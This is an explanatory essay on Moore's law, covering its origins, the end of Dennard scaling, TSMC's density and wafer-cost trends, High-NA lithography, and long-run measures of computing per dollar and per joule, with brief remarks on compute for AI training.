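# Moore's Law and What Now Drives Progress in Computing and AI

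## What does Moore's law say?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, at little extra cost. It is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who published the first version in 1965 and later co-founded the chipmaker Intel. It is not a law of physics. Moore called it an observation and a projection in an interview that Courtland published as *The Law That's Not a Law* (2015), and said that people now use the name for almost anything that grows exponentially. This loose use causes much of the confusion about whether the law still holds.

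A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts: a small voltage at one terminal turns a current between two others on or off. Computers calculate and store data with very large numbers of these switches. Around 1960 engineers still wired most circuits together by hand, from individual transistors, resistors, capacitors and diodes. An integrated circuit, or chip, puts all those components and the wiring between them on one piece of silicon. The lithography specialist Chris Mack tells the early history in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore directed research, announced the first silicon integrated circuit in 1961. It had four transistors. By 1965 the company was preparing a chip with about 64 components, a count that took in resistors and the rest. (Transistors later came to dominate chips, so people now count only those.)

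### The cheapest number of components

In 1965 chips cost much more than the hand-wired circuits they replaced, and the main buyers were NASA and the US military. Moore told Gibbs in the 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore* that he had wanted to persuade people that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics. He noticed the doubling while writing the article to make that argument.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) described how the cost per component falls to a minimum and then rises as more components are put on a chip. It falls at first because a simple chip costs about the same to make and package whether it holds five components or ten, so each extra component spreads the fixed cost more thinly. But a chip with more components is harder to make without a fault, because flaws are scattered over the silicon and one in the wrong place ruins the whole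 chip. Past a certain point, the manufacturer throws away so many chips that the cost per component on the good ones rises.

A simplified model (not Moore's own) quantifies the trade-off. Suppose every chip costs F to make, holds n components, and works with probability e^(−n/k), where k is larger when flaws are rarer. The cost per working component is then F divided by n × e^(−n/k), which calculus shows is lowest when n = k. If k is 50, each working component costs about 12% of F on a chip with 10 components, 5.4% with 50, and 27% with 200. Halving the rate of flaws raises k to 100, which doubles the number of components on the most economical chip and halves the cost of each. Cleaner manufacturing alone therefore makes chips more complex and cheaper per component, and smaller components add to the effect.

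Sceptics at the time reasoned that if only 20% of transistors work, a circuit with eight of them works 0.2^8 of the time, or fewer than three times in a million. They wrongly treated the failures as independent. As Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum, a flaw takes up space and can ruin two neighbouring transistors at once, so a chip with eight small transistors fails about as often as a single transistor does.

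In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on a chip with 50 components. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. His best-known figure, about 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, came from a different graph. That graph had five points, covering 1959 to 1964 according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and the line through them showed the number of components doubling every year. Ten more doublings from about 64 components give 64 × 1,024, or roughly 65,000.

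The two graphs differ slightly. Tuomi pointed out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore had switched from cost curves to a list of existing chips, which he treated as if they were the cheapest ones. On the cost curves, the optimum rose from about 10 components in 1962 to 50 in 1965, and Moore forecast 1,000 for 1970. Both increases amount to a doubling every 14 to 16 months. The difference hardly mattered for an argument about cheap electronics, and Moore later said he had never expected the forecast to be precise.

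### From one year to two, and the stray 18 months

Ten years later, Moore broke the growth since 1959 into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). The largest chips were now about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed about 32 times as many components into the same space. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but yearly doubling since 1959 implied about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the silicon. Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other causes, but little more could be gained from it. A new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, had almost no empty space left, so Moore allowed for at most another factor of four. With only bigger chips and finer lines to drive growth, he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the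 end of the decade.

Moore's numbers were rougher than people often assume. The last chip on his graph, a charge-coupled memory, held 16,384 bits. Tuomi notes that it sits at about 32,000 components on the graph, while the calculation treats it as having about 64,000. Moore later more or less conceded the point, saying at an anniversary event transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005) that the ten doublings he had predicted came out as nine. The memory then failed as a product because traces of radioactivity in its packaging corrupted the data. As a result, Mollick (2006) observes, the slowdown Moore had predicted by 1980 came almost at once. Moore was right about the new growth rate but overestimated the number of components.

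Moore also changed what he was counting. His 1965 forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, while his 1975 forecast was about the most complex chip that anyone could sell. The two-year rule therefore describes the most complex chips, and most products have far fewer components. In a 1979 paper by Moore that Tuomi discusses, most of Intel's then-recent chips had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the most complex chips possible.

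Even so, the forecast held up. At the 2005 event, Moore said the actual doubling time since 1975 had been about 21 months. His two remaining causes, which together gave 640-fold growth in sixteen years, imply almost exactly that rate. Moore credited the rule's name, long established by then, to Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology.

The popular figure of 18 months came from Intel's marketing. Dave House, a former Intel manager, explained that the doubling of transistors every two years had allowed microprocessor performance to double about every 18 months. Intel promoted the performance figure because it was a better selling point, and people then mistakenly applied it to transistors. Moore agreed with this account and gave House the credit. Tuomi found the same mistake in the 2001 edition of the chip industry's own technology roadmap.

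### Six quantities under one name

By the 1990s, "Moore's law" could mean a trend in component counts, speed or price. People use the name for at least six quantities, each of which depends on something besides transistor size.

| Quantity | Usual measure | What else changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density | transistors per square millimetre | how tightly designers pack the layout |
| Transistors per chip | a count | the area of the chip |
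| Cost per transistor | dollars | the cost of processing silicon; the share of chips that work |
| Speed | operations per second | circuit design; how many operations run in parallel |
| Energy per operation | joules | operating voltage; how far data must travel |
| Performance per dollar | operations per second per dollar | profit margins; memory and other parts of the system |

Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of transistors per chip, with a condition about cost. For decades the other quantities improved alongside, so few people bothered to separate them, but they don't always improve at the same rate. In the decade before 2015, by Mack's figures, the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year while the cost of processing each unit of silicon rose by about 10% a year. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by 17 or 18% a year (0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825). At those rates, density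 doubles in 2.4 years, but cost takes 3.6 years to halve. Over the whole half-century to 2015, the cost of a transistor fell much faster, from $30 in 2015 money to about a billionth of a dollar, halving about every 17 months.

A processor can get faster without more transistors. Intel's 486 ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991, and Mollick notes that its transistor count stayed the same. Energy per operation used to fall almost automatically as transistors shrank, under a rule called Dennard scaling that broke down in the 2000s. Performance per dollar is the loosest of the six because it depends on market prices as well as manufacturing costs, and because slow memory can cancel much of the benefit of a fast processor.

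Even for a single quantity, the doubling time depends on the kind of chip. Mollick found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Tuomi found that transistor counts in Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33 months, and later about every 54 months.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and 2^(10/T) in a decade. If it grows at a yearly rate r, its doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the natural logarithm of 1 + r. Growth of 25% a year gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.223, or 3.1 years.

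| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold | 1.1 billion-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 1 million-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | 33,000-fold |
| 3.1 years | 25% | 9-fold | 800-fold |
| 5 years | 15% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The gap between growth of 41% a year and growth of 25% a year is barely noticeable after one year, but the faster trend is ahead by a factor of 3.4 after ten years and by a factor of 40 after thirty.

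Tuomi did this kind of check on real chips. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors by his figures, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months from the 4004 would have produced about 1.5 billion transistors by 2000, about 35 times the actual number. Doubling every two years gives 52 million, which is close.

Tuomi concludes that Moore's law was never valid. That seems right for the 18-month version, but his evidence against the two-year version is weaker, since the average pace between those two chips was a doubling every 24 or 25 months. His data do undermine the idea that transistor counts followed a smooth curve. Counts stagnated in the 1990s and then jumped, largely because Intel began to put memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. This change took one version of its Celeron chip from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million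 within a few months in 1998.

### The terms for AI

The same calculation applies to AI, which needs enormous amounts of computation. Most of this computation runs on AI chips, which are processors suited to the arithmetic in neural networks. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, lists the two main kinds. The graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many calculations at once, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) specialises in the large matrix operations that AI systems rely on.

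Training is the process in which a model learns from data, and inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. Developers measure this work in FLOP, single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part, and chip speed in FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international authority monitor any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, ten thousand times that threshold, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

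Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when someone finds a better method, even if the chips stay the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a related estimate for inference, in which algorithms, apart from hardware gains, cut the price of a fixed score on a science test about 3.2-fold a year. The corresponding rate for training is similar. At that rate, efficiency would double every seven months, far faster than Moore's law, though the uncertainty runs from 1.5-fold to almost 7-fold a year.

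Hardware, too, now improves in ways that Moore's count of components does not measure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) compares two generations of AI chips from Nvidia, the leading supplier. The 2026 chip does not clearly perform more arithmetic per joule than the 2024 one, because it draws roughly twice as much power. The efficiency gain Nvidia claims appears at the level of a whole rack of machines, where faster memory and tighter links between chips reduce the waste in moving data.

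The broader claim is that computing keeps advancing through chip design, networks, software and AI itself, even though transistor scaling has slowed. Testing this claim requires measuring the rate of progress from each source and separating gains due to better technology from gains due to buying more chips.

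## Which parts of Moore's law have ended?

Since around 2005, shrinking transistors has no longer been enough to make them faster and more energy-efficient. Transistor density still increases, but at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, it now takes nearly a decade to double. The cost per transistor has probably also stopped falling in the newest generations, though chipmakers don't publish the figures needed to confirm this. The number of transistors in a finished product still grows quickly, mostly because manufacturers put more silicon into it.

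### Dennard scaling and its failure

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers divide every length in a transistor by a factor k and divide the voltage by k too. A typical generation had a k of about 1.4, which shortened every length by about 30%. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays constant, and the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one. The rest follows step by step:

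- Area is length times width, so it falls by k².
- Capacitance is the charge that the transistor's control terminal, the gate, stores per volt. It is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
- Current depends on the capacitance per unit of area, which rises by k, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by k². Current therefore falls by k.
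- Delay is the time the current takes to move the gate's charge, or capacitance × voltage / current. That gives (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k, so the transistor can switch k times as often.
- Power per transistor is capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency, or 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k².
- Power per unit of area stays the same, because k² times as many transistors fit into the area and each uses 1/k² of the power.

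Each generation therefore gave designers twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same power and heat. The energy per switching operation (capacitance times voltage squared) fell by a factor of k³, to a little over a third of its previous value.

The rule failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and a lower operating voltage needs a lower threshold if the transistor is to stay fast. But some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In the early 2000s, each cut of about 0.1 volts in the threshold raised leakage roughly tenfold. Leakage also heats the chip, and a hotter chip leaks more. The table shows the result of one more generation of shrinking, with k = 1.4, when the voltage stays fixed.

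| Multiplied by | Voltage falls by k | Voltage and clock speed fixed | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area per transistor | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.96 |

If voltage stays fixed and designers also use the extra speed of smaller transistors, heat per unit of area nearly doubles. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of this problem. Since about 2005, the clock speeds of the fastest processors have stayed around 4 to 6 gigahertz (billions of cycles per second). If they had kept rising by 40% every two years from 4 gigahertz, they would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2025. Manufacturers instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip, which speeds up only the work that programmers can divide among them.

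The trend in the table's middle column led to "dark silicon", the part of a chip that must stay switched off to keep the rest cool. If power per unit of area rises by a factor of 1.4 each generation and the cooling stays the same, a chip can run 71% of its transistors at full speed after one generation, 51% after two and 26% after four. In 2011 researchers projected that 50–80% of a chip might be dark by the 8-nanometre generation, depending on its design, its cooling and the work it did. Designers usually fill the area with memory, which switches less often, or with specialised circuits that take turns running.

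More recent processes have eased the problem a little. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that N2, TSMC's newest process in volume production, uses 25–30% less power than its predecessor at the same speed and fits about 15% more transistors into the same area. Power per unit of area at a fixed clock speed therefore falls by roughly 17% (0.725 × 1.15 = 0.83), partly because density has risen so little. Customers can instead get 10–15% more speed at the same power, whereas Dennard scaling gave them 40% more speed and half the power per transistor at the same time.

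### Density

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. The numbers in names such as N3 and N2, which suggest 3 and 2 nanometres, no longer measure any physical length. James explains in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* that a new node once cut lengths by 30%, which doubled density. TSMC now uses the term "full node" for gains of 15–20%.

The table lists TSMC's own figures, some of them as reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Logic means the circuits that calculate. The mixed chip is TSMC's standard blend of 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals. Letters after a node's number, as in N3E and N2P, mark later versions of that node.

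| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Logic density | Mixed-chip density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N3E | 2022 (first N3 version) | N5 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| N2 | late 2025 | N3E | 1.2 times | 1.15 times |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | not stated | 1.07–1.10 times |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.23 times | 1.2 times |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06 times | not stated |

N5 entered production in 2020. If A14 arrives on time, mixed-chip density will have risen 1.8-fold (1.3 × 1.15 × 1.2) in eight years, a doubling time of about nine and a half years. Logic density alone will have risen 2.4-fold, a doubling time of six and a half years. Doubling every two years would have given 16-fold growth.

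These are TSMC's figures for its own products, but they agree with each other. In a 2024 conference paper on N2, TSMC reported a density gain of more than 1.15 times for the whole chip, and its product page gives 1.2 for logic and 1.15 for the chip. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei put the gain from A14 at "close to 20%". TSMC is also not slow by the industry's standards. An analysis on SemiWiki, which relied partly on estimates for Intel, placed N2 well ahead of Intel's and Samsung's competing processes in logic density.

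Much of the engineering effort now goes into keeping small transistors usable. In the older planar design, the gate lies on top of a flat channel that carries the current. When the channel is very short, current leaks underneath, where the gate has little control. The FinFET, which TSMC had used since its 16-nanometre node according to Lammers, stands the channel on edge like a fin so the gate can cover three sides. N2 replaces it with a gate-all-around transistor, whose channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets that the gate surrounds. This reduces leakage and allows further shrinking, but it doesn't by itself make the transistor much smaller.

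TSMC's A16 process gains density by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Until recently, chips carried both power and signals in layers of wiring above the transistors, so moving the power leaves more room for signals at the front. Tom's Hardware describes A16 as essentially N2P with this change, so the 7–10% gain in density comes almost entirely from the wiring. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said the process would be ready in 2026 but that customers would not need it in volume until 2027.

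On-chip memory has shrunk less than logic. Processors need a lot of SRAM, a fast memory whose cells normally use six transistors to hold one bit, to keep data close at hand. SemiWiki puts the area of one cell at 0.027 square micrometres in TSMC's 7-nanometre process. It fell to 0.021 in the 5-nanometre process (N5) and stayed there in the 3-nanometre process (N3). In *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, Tom's Hardware expected the 2-nanometre process (N2) to shrink the cell to about 0.0175, but Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, gives 0.021 again from TSMC's later presentation.

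N2 still stores about 10% more bits per square millimetre, because TSMC trimmed the circuits around the cells. Cells filled about two-thirds of a memory block at 7 nanometres and about four-fifths at N2, so this method cannot help for much longer. Memory density rose from 25 to 38 megabits per square millimetre over the seven years between the two processes, a doubling time of more than eleven years.

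The number of transistors per chip can grow faster than their density if the chip gets bigger, but a lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once. Manufacturers get around this limit by joining several pieces of silicon in one package. TSMC already makes packages 5.5 times as large as a single exposure and plans to reach 14 times in 2028, with room for about ten large processors, according to *TSMC Debuts A13 Technology at 2026 North America Technology Symposium*. The number of transistors in a package can therefore keep pace with Moore's law, but customers pay for the extra silicon.

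### The wait for High-NA lithography

Lithography prints a chip's pattern with light, and finer patterns need either a shorter wavelength or a lens that gathers light from a wider range of angles. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in older machines. The next type, High-NA (numerical aperture) EUV, keeps that wavelength but widens the range of angles, which improves the resolution from about 13 nanometres to 8. One machine costs about $400 million (The Next Web, *ASML's $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors*). It also exposes only half the usual area, so a large chip needs two exposures that line up exactly.

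Intel and TSMC have taken different approaches to High-NA EUV lithography. Intel installed the first commercial High-NA machine in 2024, and its *Press Kit* presents the machine as a way to continue the company's "pursuit of Moore's Law". In July 2026 ASML, the machine's Dutch manufacturer, announced the first mass-produced processors with some layers printed using High-NA (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). But Intel can print the same layers on ordinary EUV machines with equal yields, so these processors do not need High-NA, as The Next Web observes. They show that the machine works in a factory, but not whether it makes better or cheaper chips.

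High-NA, a tool for making finer patterns, already exists, but TSMC, the leading manufacturer, is waiting because using it would not yet pay. Zhang said in April 2026 that TSMC's engineers kept finding ways to shrink chips on existing machines and called High-NA "very, very expensive". TSMC will start using High-NA in volume in 2030, according to a later joint announcement with ASML (2026). The two companies also want to double the width of the masks that hold the pattern, which would remove the need to join half-size exposures, and aim to have the larger masks ready for production by 2033. Wei said in October that by 2030 the technology would be mature and its cost acceptable, and that starting later than competitors would not put TSMC at a disadvantage, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／High-NA規劃2030年導入*.

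### Cost per transistor

Moore's condition was that the extra transistors should add little cost. Factories make chips on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, so the cost of a transistor depends on the price of a wafer, the number of transistors that fit on it and the share of chips that work. TSMC publishes density gains but negotiates wafer prices privately, so every price below is an estimate from the press or an analyst.

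HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* collects estimates of wafer prices from China Times and Tom's Hardware. A wafer from the newest process cost about $2,000 in 2004 and $3,000 in 2014. If the three full generations in between each doubled density, the cost per transistor still fell by about 80%. Wafer prices then climbed to $10,000 for 7 nanometres in 2018 and $16,000 for 5 nanometres in 2020. The estimates for the latest nodes are $18,000–20,000 for N3, about $30,000 for N2 and up to $45,000 for A16.

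PhoneArena's *TSMC officially enters the 2nm chipset realm* likewise reports wafer prices of $30,000 for N2 and $20,000 for N3. At those prices, an N2 wafer costs 50% more and holds 15% more transistors, so each transistor costs 30% more (1.50 / 1.15 = 1.30). The same calculation for the neighbouring steps, using TSMC's mixed-chip densities and the reported prices, gives the following results.

| Step | Wafer price | Density | Cost per transistor |
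| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N5 to N3E | 13–25% higher | 1.3 times | 4–13% lower |
| N3E to N2 | 50–67% higher | 1.15 times | 30–45% higher |
| N2 to A16 | up to 50% higher | 1.07–1.10 times | up to 36–40% higher |

The calculation assumes that the same share of chips works at each node. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, allows for faulty chips in a private cost model of large AI processors. The modeled cost of a billion transistors roughly doubles, from about $5.40 at N5 to about $11 at A16, while the reported prices and densities alone imply a rise of 70–75%. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact figures, and dates the start of the rise to N2, after years in which the cost had barely fallen. The agreement between the model and the calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on estimated wafer prices.

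Prices can also rise without any change in manufacturing cost. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so production costs were less than a third of its revenue. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) forecast that N3 wafer prices would rise in the second half of the year because customers wanted more than TSMC could make. If the price of an N3 wafer rises from $20,000 to $23,000 and an N2 wafer stays at $30,000, the premium for an N2 transistor over an N3 one shrinks from 30% to 13% without N2 transistors getting any cheaper.

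Even so, scarcity probably doesn't explain the whole increase at N2. TSMC told investors in July that starting N2 production would take 3 to 4 percentage points off its margin, which means that N2 earned a lower margin than the company's average despite its high price. New processes usually start out expensive, so part of this effect should be temporary. But building the capacity also costs more. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at N5 and costs $28–30 billion at N2, an increase of at least 75% for about 50% more transistors per wafer. Geoffrey Yeap, who led the development of N2, said that it met its targets "at the projected cost", but Lammers's account of his remarks doesn't give that cost.

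The higher cost of a transistor at N2 does not raise the cost of the cheapest transistor on the market, because designers can stay with N3 or N5. The newest process therefore no longer provides what Moore's 1965 article called the minimum cost per component. Many customers still move to N2 for its lower power and higher speed. N2 grew from 3% of TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

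### Did official prices hide the gains?

Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights who defended Moore's law for more than forty years, now considers it dead. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) argues that the cost of processing each unit of silicon is rising faster than density. Hutcheson's *Moore's Law broken?* recalls that Moore proposed a test in the 1990s, under which the law would fail if that cost rose by more than 30%. When density doubled, a 30% increase still left each transistor 35% cheaper. With a density gain of 15%, any cost increase above 15% makes each transistor more expensive. Hutcheson adds that general inflation of 4% a year, or 8.2% over two years, would by itself outweigh a 7% gain in density.

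Economists have argued over an earlier apparent slowdown, in the official US price index for microprocessors. The index fell steeply until the mid-2000s and barely fell afterward. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015), by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, traced much of the change to how statisticians built the index, which followed the price of each chip model over time. Suppose a $300 processor gets a successor that is twice as fast and also costs $300. The index records the improvement if Intel cuts the old model to $150, but it stays flat if Intel leaves the old model at $300, even though buyers now get twice the speed for their money.

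Because Intel moved from the first practice towards the second in the mid-2000s, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel used a hedonic index, which estimates what buyers pay for a given level of performance. They found that prices were still falling by more than 40% a year up to 2013. But in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), Kenneth Flamm weighed several price indexes together with evidence on manufacturing costs and chip quality, and concluded that progress really had slowed. The choice of performance test matters because a benchmark that uses every core counts gains that users don't get from programs that run on only one.

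The economists' work does not refute Hutcheson, because their hedonic index stops in 2013, before most of the increase in wafer prices. The index also measures the price of performance, which can fall while transistors get more expensive if designers get more performance from each one or sellers accept less profit.

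## Does the trend extend to computing as a whole?

The amount of computing a dollar buys grew exponentially for about sixty years after the mid-1940s, usually faster than the number of transistors on a chip. The growth began before computers contained any transistors, so the trend is broader than Moore's law. The record since 2005 mostly contradicts the stronger claim that growth keeps accelerating as better technologies replace older ones. The speed of a single processor, the energy efficiency of computers and the density of hard disks have all improved more slowly this century than before.

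### Curves that bend upward

In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, plotted how many millions of instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. By his account, calculators were a thousand times faster than hand calculation by 1940, and a millionfold improvement followed between 1940 and 1980, which implies a doubling every four years and then every two. In *Power and Presence* (1998), the book chapter that contains the chart, he put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and one year by the late 1990s. His line curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be straight.

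The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a general theory on the same pattern. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 well-known machines. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

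In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off as engineers exhaust its potential. By then another technology is ready to take over, so computing as a whole keeps improving exponentially even though no single technology does. Kurzweil expected ordinary chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow them.

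Kurzweil uses a simple model to argue that growth should accelerate. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, N, which also grows exponentially, and lets W grow at a rate proportional to N × V. The growth rate itself then rises exponentially. Kurzweil's formula for this case has the square of time in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise only linearly, but solving the equations correctly gives the result he wanted. The model assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, and Kurzweil offers no separate test of that assumption.

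Neither curve shows how much computing people used. Moravec noted that most AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became a thousand times cheaper over that period, but researchers moved from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations, so individual AI programs gained almost no power.

### Nordhaus's measurements

Putting an adding machine and a personal computer on one chart requires deciding how many additions count as equal to one run of a modern program. The economist William Nordhaus did this more carefully than Moravec or Kurzweil. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at 1, based on someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

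Nordhaus compared early devices by how long they took to add numbers. For computers from the 1940s to the 1970s, he mainly used a formula that combines calculating speed, memory, word length and the time spent on input and output. For later machines he used benchmarks, which are timed runs of standard programs. He then linked the measures into one index covering 253 devices. He included running costs and capital costs in the cost of a computation, assuming 10% interest and 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year.

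Errors could build up when several measures are linked in a row, so Nordhaus had a colleague check the end of the chain directly. A 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer performed 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. By Moravec's formula, this made it 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion on the index. The two figures are close, but the check covered only arithmetic, not the programs that people mostly run.

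Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, which the table converts into ordinary yearly growth.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | about 1%, indistinguishable from zero | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 11 months |
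| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

These rates changed unevenly. Growth was close to zero until it rose sharply in 1944, give or take a few years, by Nordhaus's estimate. It then slowed for three decades before reaching its highest rate after 1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

Nordhaus disagrees most with Moravec and Kurzweil about the period before the Second World War. He found that the best machines of that time were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, while Moravec's figure for 1940 is a thousand. Nordhaus had price and performance data he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 devices from before 1940, and he warns of large errors. But an anecdote he tells suggests that the low figures are plausible. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five. If Nordhaus is right, much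 of the upward bend in the longer curves comes from joining a nearly flat period to a steep one.

After World War II, computing power grew faster than transistor counts. Nordhaus took Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months, which is faster than transistor counts actually grew, and still found that performance grew about 18% a year faster than that from 1982 to 2001. Dennard scaling explains part of the difference, because each generation of chips had more transistors and they switched faster, which together gave 2.8 times as many switching operations per second as the generation before.

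Buyers of whole computers gained less than the index suggests, because they also pay for disks, cases and software. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809.

### Computations per joule

In 2011, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in computations per joule, had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s. This trend is known as Koomey's law. It began with vacuum tubes, so shrinking transistors cannot explain all of it. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reanalyzed the same data and found that the doubling time had lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000, when Dennard scaling was coming to an end. Efficiency increases 83-fold in a decade at the earlier rate and 14-fold at the later one.

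Later data confirm the slowdown. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, studied supercomputers from 2008 to 2023 and found that the best efficiency doubled every 2.29 years. Performance doubled every 1.85 years, so power use also rose, doubling about every ten years if both rates describe the same machines. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient supercomputer performed 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, with little progress in the latest rankings. AI chips have improved slightly faster. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimates a rate equivalent to doubling about every two years.

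These figures describe machines running at full speed, but most laptops do so only 1–2% of the time. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD argued in Electronic Design in 2016 that efficiency in typical use matters more. By that measure, the efficiency of AMD's laptops had doubled every 1.7 years since 2008, because designers had cut the power that idle parts consume. Koomey and Naffziger expected the old limits to return once idle power was close to zero and there was nothing left to cut. Supercomputers also benefit little from these savings because they are rarely idle.

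Physics allows computers to become far more energy-efficient. In *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, Koomey cites the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 estimate that engineers could in theory cut the energy per computation by a factor of 100 billion. By 2011, computers had improved by a factor of less than 100,000. The slowdown therefore reflects the limits of present transistors and circuits rather than those of physics.

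### The speed of a single processor

Improvement has slowed most clearly in how fast a single processor runs ordinary programs. Hennessy and Patterson's *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of a standard textbook, tracks this speed with the integer benchmarks from SPEC, an industry body that publishes performance tests. The benchmarks include compressing files and compiling code.

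| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main cause of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | better chip manufacturing |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | new processor designs; clock speeds rising almost 40% a year |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | end of Dennard scaling; fewer instructions left to overlap |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | limits on dividing work among cores |
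| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | slower progress in transistors |

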